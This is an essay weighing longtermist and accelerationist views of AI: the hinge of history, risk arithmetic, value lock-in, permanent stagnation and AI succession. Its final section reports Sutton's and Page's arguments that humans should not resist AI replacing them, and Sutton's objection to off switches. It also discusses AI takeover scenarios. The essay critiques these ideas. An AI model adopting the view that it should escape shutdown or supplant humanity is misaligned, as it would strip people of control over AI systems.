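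Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raised a different objection, that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast number of people will live after us. If we knew that, we would also know that humanity was not about to go extinct, and reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be urgent. Parfit, however, had meant that this is a dangerous time which humanity might not survive.

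Allowing for extinction changes the odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

0.1 × 10⁶ / (7.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure. Most of the increase comes from futures with few people in them, where it is easier to be near the top. Mogensen's point therefore does more to justify worrying about extinction than to show that people today can steer a galactic civilisation.

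### If the danger never passes

A century can decide a vast future only if the future lasts. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that longtermists who believe that existential risk is very high have trouble explaining why it would. If every century has the same value v and the same risk r, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century, a 64% chance of getting through two and a 51% chance of getting through three. The whole series adds up to four centuries. (Counting the one in which the catastrophe happens makes it five.)

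Suppose that people remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. The expected future rises from four centuries to five. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds a tenth of a century.

Expansion into space doesn't fix the argument. If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, the value of each century might grow with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 centuries like the present one if the risk stays at 20% a century, but 75 billion if it starts and stays at 0.02%. The longtermist case for astronomical stakes therefore depends on the risk being low.

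The solution is again the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad's calculations show how short the dangerous period has to be. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one and assuming a 20% risk per century while the peril lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
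|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

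Thorstad doubts most of the reasons for expecting safety soon. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting, so that governments protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so even complete unity would increase the number of people their governments have to protect less than sevenfold, whereas the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology.

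Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission matters a great deal, because most longtermists who worry about AI would give this argument. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. If that risk returned every century, humanity could expect to survive only one more century. But people will develop such AI for the first time only once, so Irving's estimate fits a short time of perils better than a constant danger.

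*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a small chance of lasting safety makes reducing risk now very valuable. If high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives that outcome only a 1% chance should still value the cut at 160 centuries. Thorstad's paper therefore refutes anyone who expects high risk for ever, but it has much less force against someone who thinks AI might make civilisation safe.

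### What changed by 2026

By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind about the hinge of history. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from how a technology or an epidemic works had made better forecasts about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who expected broad trends to continue. He admitted that superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, did not share his new views.

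He also had a specific reason to think the next five to ten years are special. AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which it can do only once, and investment can't keep multiplying at the same rate afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade. If the past century had gone that fast, people would have had to make the same decisions in a tenth of the time. The Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

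In 2026, some forecasters came to expect even faster AI progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, whose research Karnofsky had drawn on, gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI would almost fully automate AI research that year. Within weeks Cotra wrote that the accompanying software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice the earlier estimate. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter issue that carried the speech, he called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

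Many of these forecasters work at AI companies or closely with them. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that public debate now takes for granted that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. The best answer to her is that Cotra erred by expecting too little. Karnofsky's argument required AI to be able to automate research by 2100, and people are now arguing about whether that will happen this decade, so this part of his case is much stronger than it was in 2021.

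The forecasts concern the first step of Karnofsky's argument and part of the second, but they do not cover how long the resulting civilisation would last. MacAskill's long odds are now a poor reason to doubt that AI will transform the world this century, though they are still a reasonable one to doubt that everyone who lives afterwards will have less chance than we do to change the world's course.

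Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president, and has a large financial stake in the company through her. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), he described AI as potentially the second advanced species ever. He scored humanity's handling of it close to zero out of ten, but still put the odds of things going well at roughly even. He also thought a few months with AI of about human ability could yield millions of person-years of safety work. If so, the decisive period could be far shorter than a century.

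In 2020, MacAskill considered saving money for centuries before giving it away. He still thinks about when to give, but over a much shorter period. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss how donors should spend money during and after an intelligence explosion, including on AI labour.

### Whether accelerationists believe in a decisive century

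If the universe favours growth, as Jezos and bayeslord wrote in July 2022, no century should be decisive. A civilisation that turned away from growth in 2030 would face the same pressure to grow in 2130 and 2230. Life on every other planet would face it too, so a stagnant Earth would make little difference to the galaxy.

Astronomers have found no signs of alien civilizations, which is a problem for this view. An accelerationist can answer, as Karnofsky does, that intelligent life is rare, which would make what happens on Earth more important. But the accelerationist would then have to admit that the tendency in physics is weak or that something usually blocks it.

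Accelerationists campaign as though something on Earth could stop humanity's growth. In 2026 Verdon warned that a world government might hold humanity back until an asteroid struck. His warning makes sense if the universe pushes civilisations to grow but a strong enough government can stop one from growing. On that reading, present AI policy decides whether humanity spreads through the galaxy or goes extinct.

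Other accelerationists, such as Andreessen in 2023, want faster progress for the sake of people alive now, an argument that doesn't require this century to decide the cosmic future. Maréchal describes a similar idea behind SpaceX's share offering, that superintelligence will solve humanity's problems and people therefore have a moral duty to build it quickly. A cure delayed by ten years is a disaster for those who die waiting, but it still helps everyone born afterwards.

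Campaigning is also weak evidence of cosmic beliefs. Torres (2026), who doesn't want to settle the galaxy, wrote in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* after the November midterm elections that new possibilities had opened up for shaping the AI race. Torres is founding an institute to take advantage of them.

Verdon's argument depends on stagnation lasting. On Ord's estimates of natural risk, a stagnant humanity could expect to wait about 100 million years before the asteroid that Verdon fears, and about a million years before a natural catastrophe of any kind. If the world government fell after 200 years and growth resumed, about one in every 25 million reachable galaxies would have moved out of reach during the delay. This century would be decisive in Verdon's sense only if the government outlasted every state in history by hundreds of thousands of years, or did damage that nobody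 could repair after it fell.

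## Fear of locked-in values and fear of permanent stagnation

Longtermists worry about lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. Accelerationists worry that regulators or a world government will halt progress for good. A government that permanently stopped technological progress would realise both fears. No government has ever lasted long enough to do what Verdon fears, but one with advanced AI might.

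### How rulers could make their values permanent

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by how much uncertainty an event removes about some feature of civilisation in the long run. Before the event, the feature could turn out in many different ways. Afterwards, only a few of those remain likely. The feature can still change over time. For example, an event that made it nearly certain that civilisation would alternate between boom and collapse for ever would count as lock-in.

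Laws and values usually drift because rulers die, their successors want different things, and judges reinterpret old texts. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill restates the three researchers' argument by imagining a dominant state that wants to keep its constitution for ever. The state trains an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, builds its police and military robots to obey that AI, and stores copies of the AI in several places. As its working AIs learn and change, the state reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

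Copying makes very long periods conceivable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and technicians replace failed copies at the end of the year. With ten copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

so the chance of losing them all at some point in a billion years is about one in 100 billion. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. A war could destroy every storage site, and a flaw in the original would be present in all the copies.

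The first step is to give an AI a complicated goal and verify that it has kept it, which nobody can yet do. AI safety researchers are trying to learn how. If they succeed, they will make an AI takeover less likely but also give rulers the main tool for lock-in.

A permanent regime need not be harsh. MacAskill points out that rulers who could choose the preferences of new minds, whether AIs or children, would not need to spy on them. A democracy with good intentions might also make sure that every new generation shared its moral views, but it would then lose whatever progress comes from young people disagreeing with their elders.

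Leaders might also make their rule permanent in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". They secure power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. If each stage has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance of completing the 27 stages needed to pass a billion years is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. By contrast, a government with a 90% chance of surviving each decade has only about one chance in 40,000 of lasting a thousand years. If each stage also had half the risk of failure of the one before, the leaders would have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever.

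These probabilities are only examples, but the result depends heavily on each stage being longer than the last without being riskier. Many past rulers used their power to get more, yet most of their regimes fell within a few generations. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if AI removes what brought those regimes down, including death, rebellion, foreign rivals and mistakes.

### The first division of space

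Settlers could cause lock-in without any such plan. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first can keep it. MacAskill considers several ways of sharing out the stars. If settlers keep whatever they reach, the groups that are strongest when expansion starts will stay strongest. A government auction would favor the richest groups. Owners could trade or give away their systems later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

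Defenders have never kept such an advantage for long. Castles and trenches worked until somebody invented a better way to attack them. MacAskill answers that inventions will eventually run out, and that a stalemate could last once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can.

*How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the same danger could arise earlier, within the solar system. A single country or company could take the solar system's unclaimed resources and gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Accelerationists value competition partly because it keeps any one group from taking control, but a race for the solar system could end with a permanent winner.

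### Whether the effects would wash out

A common objection is that the effects of our choices will fade or cancel out over time. A Bronze Age farmer could not have predicted or steered the twenty-first century, and a billion years is far longer. People who make this objection usually treat extinction as an exception, because it is permanent. They conclude that longtermists should try to ensure that humanity survives and leave the quality of the future to whoever lives in it.

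MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens will one day settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Taking both chances as 50% and independent, the chance that somebody fills the gap is

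1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Someone who expects those civilisations to be as good as ours should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if space would otherwise stay empty.

AI takeover creates a further problem for the objection. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. Preventing the takeover is good for the distant future only if a human civilisation would be better than the AI's, which is a judgement about quality. Anyone who thinks such judgements are hopeless has no long-term reason to prevent it.

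MacAskill's main reply is that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future. A ball on a roulette wheel, for example, moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He estimates, based on personal judgement and not data, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

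The reply shows that some effects could last. It is less successful in showing that people can predict whether those effects will be good or bad, which MacAskill accepts longtermists also need to do. They probably can in some cases. For example, a global dictator is more likely than an average person to be cruel, and would never have to listen to a moral argument. It is much harder to predict whether auctioning the stars would turn out better than letting settlers claim them. So the wash-out objection still has force against detailed plans for the distant future, but little against trying to avoid a permanent dictatorship.

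### The fear of a world that stops

Jezos and bayeslord think that central control fails even when the people in charge mean well. An economy is chaotic, and officials can only steer it with models simple enough for people to understand. Watching everyone wouldn't solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a simple model before acting on it. Information also gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads downwards. Officials therefore tend to suppress variety to make their job easier, and sooner or later a more adaptable society overtakes theirs.

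In his manifesto, Andreessen names stagnation as an enemy. He also attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, and blames it for blocking civilian nuclear power. He is complaining about decades of lost growth rather than a permanent halt.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, fears a stagnation much closer to permanent, and describes it in religious terms. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him calling the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" who argue for a world government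 to stop science.

Thiel had explained how he thought this would work in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. Stopping everyone on Earth from building dangerous AI would require monitoring every keystroke, which only a power able to control the whole world could do. People would normally refuse such a power, but they might accept it if they were frightened enough. They would then have nowhere to escape to, and no outside state could pressure the government. Thiel also thinks that politics turns vicious without growth, because one person can then gain only if another loses.

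Thiel accepts that new technologies are dangerous, but he told the Hoover Institution that going without them is more dangerous, and that a world state might fail to prevent the catastrophe anyway. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a November 2025 essay in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe see this future in the Japanese comic *One Piece*, where a world government has ruled for 800 years and suppressed old technology. They say a Christian given a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon should answer "Neither".

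Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, objects that international agreements don't work the way Thiel fears. Countries carry out the Paris climate accord through their own parliaments and courts, and voters can remove the governments that signed it. This is a good answer about climate policy but a less convincing one about AI, since a treaty that left enforcement to each country might not stop a country that wanted to cheat. In a later article, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes how closely Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

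A bigger weakness is that a ban on AI would deprive the government of the tool it needs for permanence. Its human police would grow old, take bribes and change their minds, like the police of earlier regimes. The danger is much greater if the government bans advanced AI for everyone else and keeps it for itself. In a middle case, officials might ban stronger systems but use existing ones to read everybody's messages. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could serve the Antichrist, and this account of lock-in gives his suggestion some support.

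### What Fisher's theorem proves

Jezos and bayeslord support their case for variety with a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It links the rate at which natural selection raises a population's fitness to the genetic variance in fitness. A simple version is easy to derive. Suppose that each type of organism makes up a share p of the population and leaves w offspring, and that its offspring are exactly like it. If the average of w is w̄, each type's share in the next generation is p × w / w̄, and average fitness changes by

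Δw̄ = variance of w / w̄

For example, if half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and the other half 1.1, the average is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025. Average fitness therefore rises by about 0.0024 in one generation. If the two halves have fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.3, the average is the same but the variance is 25 times as large, so the average rises 25 times as fast.

More experiments can speed up improvement without leading to a better result. Suppose everyone starts with a fitness of 1.05, and half the population then drops to 0.5, which lowers the average to 0.775. Because the variance is now large, the average recovers quickly, reaching 0.87 in one generation. But it can never exceed 1.05, because selection only spreads the best type already there. More variance helps in the long run only if some of the new types are better than the old ones.

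Policies also spread differently from genes. Children inherit their parents' genes whether or not anyone understands what the genes do, whereas governments often copy policies that failed elsewhere or ignore ones that worked. Even in biology, Fisher's theorem covers only the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection on inherited differences, and a worsening environment can cancel out that change. If one company's success makes the world more dangerous for all the others, average fitness may fall while selection works exactly as the theorem describes.

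The theorem is least useful for deciding what to do about extinction. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster that kills everyone. The chance that humanity survives ten years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Selection would not lower that risk, because it weeds out a careless laboratory only if more careful ones survive that laboratory's mistake, and in this case they would die too.

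The same reasoning counts against a world government, however. If 200 countries regulate AI differently and one gets it badly wrong, the rest can learn from it, provided that the damage stays inside that country. If one authority regulates for everyone, its errors affect everyone. A sensible policy might therefore allow a great deal of freedom where people can recover from mistakes, as in medicine, energy and most uses of AI, and very little where they can't, as in building systems that could escape all control. People can't use Fisher's theorem to decide which technologies belong in which group.

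### Stagnation on the longtermists' own list

Thiel misdescribes Bostrom as an enemy of science. Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" divides existential catastrophes into four classes, including permanent stagnation. The classes depend on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much control over nature as it could ever have.

| Bostrom's class | What happens | An example |
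|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered pandemic kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A world government suppresses research for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irreversibly bad | An immortal dictator settles the galaxy |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | Later settlers destroy each other |

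Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, accelerationists mainly fear the second, permanent stagnation, while MacAskill's essay is mainly about the third, flawed realization. Bostrom regards all four as losses of nearly everything the future could have contained.

Thiel is more accurate about a later paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). In it, Bostrom argued that someone may eventually invent a technology that makes mass destruction easy, and that civilisation would then need far stronger policing and global governance to survive. But his claim was conditional, and he discussed how such powers could themselves produce a lasting tyranny.

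MacAskill worries more about stagnation than Bostrom does, for reasons Verdon could agree with. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still. A civilisation that stopped progressing at the wrong moment might have the means to engineer a pandemic but not the means to stop one, and it would run that risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

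Thiel writes in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* that the Antichrist interests him mostly because "nobody else is talking about it". He told the Hoover Institution that this neglect was a reason to worry more about a world state than about Armageddon. Neglect can justify looking into a danger without being evidence that the danger is likely. People also haven't neglected this one. The economist Bryan Caplan made much the same argument in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian and stay that way.

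MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a more detailed route to lock-in. A rapid series of inventions would bring dangers, such as cheap biological weapons, that would give governments good reason to introduce widespread surveillance. It would also protect whoever was in power. They might intend it to last only until the emergency was over, and then find that they could use it to stay in power for the next 20 years.

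Since both sides count permanent stagnation as a disaster, they can state their disagreement about any particular pause in AI development as a comparison of two probabilities. On the total view, a frozen civilisation loses almost as much of the future as a dead one. A pause is then worth having if

r > q

where r is the amount by which it lowers the chance of extinction or a disastrous lock-in, and q is the chance that it never ends. If a pause cuts the risk by two percentage points and has a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent, it is a good bet. If the chance of permanence is 5%, it is a bad one.

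Someone who cares only about people alive today should consider extinction much worse than permanent stagnation. Stagnation would deny eight billion people future cures and wealth, but extinction would kill them all. Andreessen's case rests on the interests of the living, so he can call stagnation a serious harm, but he can't use it to justify an equal risk of extinction. Stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction only if the loss of the cosmic future also counts.

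### Telling a pause from a freeze

People have restrained technologies before, and some of those restraints lasted a long time.

| Restraint | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium on some genetic engineering | July 1974 to February 1975 | A conference agreed on safety rules |
| US funding pause on making certain viruses more dangerous | 2014 to 2017 | The government adopted a review process |
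| No new nuclear reactors approved in the United States | 1978 to 2012 | Regulators approved two in Georgia |
| US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land | From 1973; repeal ordered in 2025 | President Trump ordered the repeal |
| Japan's limits on making guns | Early 1600s to 1850s | Foreign warships arrived |
| Bans on cloning humans, in many countries | Late 1990s onwards | Still in force |

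These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and they don't all fit the label neatly. High costs did as much as regulators to stop American utilities from ordering reactors, and historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns. But the differences between the cases are informative.

The two shortest pauses began with a particular worry, and those responsible used the time to work out rules for resuming. The ban on supersonic flight set no conditions for lifting it. It limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer who built a quiet supersonic aircraft still couldn't fly it over land at full speed. Accelerationists can fairly say that a temporary worry turned into a rule that lasted half a century. But the rule wasn't permanent, and by Ord's figures for how fast the reachable universe is shrinking, even a 250-year delay would be trivial.

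Most of these restraints also left somebody free to carry on. France and China kept building reactors while American regulators approved none, so everyone could see what the Americans were missing. Japan came closest to a closed system, and outsiders ended its isolation, but a world authority would have no outsiders. These precedents are therefore somewhat reassuring about national bans and voluntary pauses, but much less informative about the world authority that Thiel fears.

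People also can't simply wait to see whether a pause becomes permanent. If leaders can extend their power in stages, the point of no return may come years before the rules look permanent, so people need evidence they can see early. A pause is more likely to end if it expires unless legislators vote to renew it, and if the people who write the rules say in advance which test results would let work resume. Signs of a permanent freeze include officials repeatedly changing the test after developers pass it, and safety research stopping along with other AI work, which would leave nobody able to meet the conditions for resuming.

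The most worrying sign would be that the officials enforcing a pause still had advanced AI and had begun using it to watch their critics or replace their soldiers. They would then be acquiring the means to make the pause permanent, even if the law set an expiry date. By contrast, inspectors can prevent a large training run by counting chips in data centres, without reading anybody's messages, and the next government can end the inspections.

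## Whether AI may succeed humanity

Longtermists and accelerationists both think it would be a disaster if civilisation stopped for ever. They agree much less about AI succession, in which civilisation keeps growing but AI replaces humanity as its main bearer. Some people would welcome this, or at least not resist it. Others would accept it only if the machines had good lives and good values, and still others think humans should remain whatever the machines are like.

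| What happens | Those who welcome succession | Those who want good successors | Those who want humans to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and happy AIs fill the galaxy | Good | Good, apart from any killing | Bad |
| Humans die out and unfeeling AIs fill the galaxy | Good, if intelligence is what matters | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Humans keep the solar system and happy AIs take the rest | Good | Good | Acceptable to many |
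| Humans spread slowly and AI stays a tool | A lost opportunity | Good, but perhaps smaller | Best |

AI could succeed humanity without killing anyone. Birth rates could stay below replacement until the last humans die of old age among thriving machines. On a person-affecting view this would harm nobody, and on the total view it might be an excellent outcome. Only someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake would have a reason to regret it.

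### The case for giving way

In 2022, Jezos and bayeslord contrasted their movement with transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings, by disclaiming any allegiance to biology. They write that some accelerationists, including Jezos, consider themselves "post-humanists". In their view, consciousness must move to non-biological materials to reach the stars, and people will one day see attachment to the human form much as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every species had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", humans would never have existed.

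The fork that led to humans is an awkward example, because chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours about six or seven million years ago, are now endangered, mostly because of us. A chimpanzee who could foresee this would have had good reason to object. It is also unclear whether Jezos and bayeslord expect new minds to replace people or people to move their own minds into machines. Many who want humanity to continue might accept the second outcome.

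Other accelerationists reject succession. Andreessen says the "techno-capital machine" serves people. Buterin calls his own version d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, and would rather enhance human minds than leave them behind. Even Verdon and bayeslord have supported aligning AI with human welfare, which is hard to reconcile with indifference about who inherits the universe.

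The most distinguished advocate of succession is not part of the movement. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. Sutton gave a four-step argument in a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*:

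1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His first step is true but doesn't prove much, since many countries have banned human cloning without a world government forcing them to. The second and third look much more plausible at the end of 2026 than they did a decade ago. The fourth is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees through intelligence, but the most intelligent humans do not generally rule the rest, because power also depends on wealth, law and control of the army. An AI might be so much more intelligent than humans that these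 other factors wouldn't matter, as with humans and chimpanzees, but Sutton needs to argue for that. His conclusion also covers humans who enhance themselves, so it could come true without machines replacing anyone.

Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good. Sutton argues for that separately. In his account, the universe has passed through four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand their creations and can improve them. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace this next step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

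Engineers do not understand today's AI systems in the way Sutton's account requires. They design the training process, but they cannot tell from the resulting system what goals it has or why it behaves as it does. By Sutton's own distinction, these systems are closer to offspring than to designed objects.

Sutton also has a moral objection to control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at the University of Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay by the writer David A. Price on people with views like Sutton's. Sutton asked Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. If an AI could suffer or had a life to lose, this would be a serious objection to off switches, but it would not show that the AI should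 be in charge, since adult humans have rights and still live under laws that other people enforce.

His position on what people may do about succession has softened, or at least gained a condition. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined that AI kills everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that "we should not resist succession". In the 2025 interview he said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, but did not explain what should happen if most people refuse.

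### Musk, Page and the "bootloader"

Google co-founder Larry Page is the best-known businessman to have defended succession, but nearly everything public about his view comes from other people. Obsolete reports that he considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Page may never have used the second phrase, which Walter Isaacson uses to summarize Page's attitude in his 2023 biography of Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue, gives a more sympathetic account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He writes that Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable step in cosmic evolution and believed the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

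Musk gave his account again in an interview that the magazine Tablet released on 1 December 2026. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Musk recalls that he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they discussed AI dozens of times or more. He says that at his birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness, and Page called him a "speciesist". Musk asked which team Page was on, and says that this exchange finally led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

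The accounts report the same insult but date the party differently. Isaacson puts it in 2013, while a New York Times report from December 2023 puts it in July 2015, five months before OpenAI's launch. The later date fits Musk's story better. For much of the time he was telling this story, Musk was suing OpenAI and had a legal interest in its founding purpose, though Tegmark had published the insult years before.

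The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous. Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whichever species feels it. If an AI can suffer as a human does, ignoring its pain because it runs on silicon would be a prejudice. But Musk had asked only that humans continue to exist. Someone can object to humanity being replaced without being prejudiced against the AIs that would replace it, and can still give those AIs full moral weight.

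Musk's view has since moved some way towards Page's. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces the change through his posts about bootloaders, the small programs that start a computer's main software and then stop. In August 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without expressing regret. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026), he said that the role might count as a success if humanity spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about AI's dangers. By then he was running a company that had sold shares on the promise of putting AI in orbit.

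In the Tablet interview he still didn't think humans should give way to machines, though he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He said that capturing even a small part of the Sun's energy could support a quadrillion times as much intelligence as all human brains combined, although by Bostrom's figures that would take roughly the Sun's whole output. His favourite picture of the future is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent machines look after humans and help them to flourish.

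In Huxiu's account of the interview, Musk is trying to maximise the future reach of "human consciousness". 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Phoenix, leaves out "human". The difference matters because a universe full of conscious machines would completely meet the aim Phoenix reports but hardly meet the one Huxiu reports.

Musk says humans should remain as a backup because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have shown that they can survive on Earth. This practical reason is sensible for now, but if machines ran reliably for a thousand years, he would need another one. The question "Which team are you on?" appeals instead to loyalty, which gives people a reason to want humans around however reliable machines become.

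### Successors worth having

Longtermism does not require Musk's preference for humans over AI successors. Bostrom defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his larger estimate of the lives at stake includes only simulated minds. Ord writes of "humanity" in *The Precipice*, but says the word should include any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. On both views, a galaxy of happy digital minds could fulfil humanity's potential.

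Longtermists fear an AI that ends or ignores everything that matters. Yudkowsky argued in "Value Is Fragile" (2009) that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth, because those values have many parts and losing one can ruin the rest. For instance, a civilisation that kept every human value except a liking for novelty might replay its best moment for ever. A machine could be highly intelligent and conscious yet value nothing a person would recognise as good.

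In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks when an unaligned AI would be a good successor to humanity. An unaligned AI, as he uses the term, isn't trying to do what people want. It would be a good successor if people could reasonably hand over the universe to it. Christiano separates this question from whether the AI deserves sympathy. An AI, like a person, can deserve moral concern and still be a terrible choice for dictator.

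Christiano thinks that optimists picture AI as humanity's child, but could as easily compare it with the companies people create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy pursuing some strange goal derived from profit. This might have moral value, but people shouldn't assume that it would.

Arena partly answers this comparison by noting that modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, from novels to forum posts, and are therefore less alien than earlier theorists expected. This counts in favour of kinship, but a system that can describe kindness in any style need not be kind. Developers also train these systems to complete tasks and win high scores, which makes them somewhat more like PepsiCo again.

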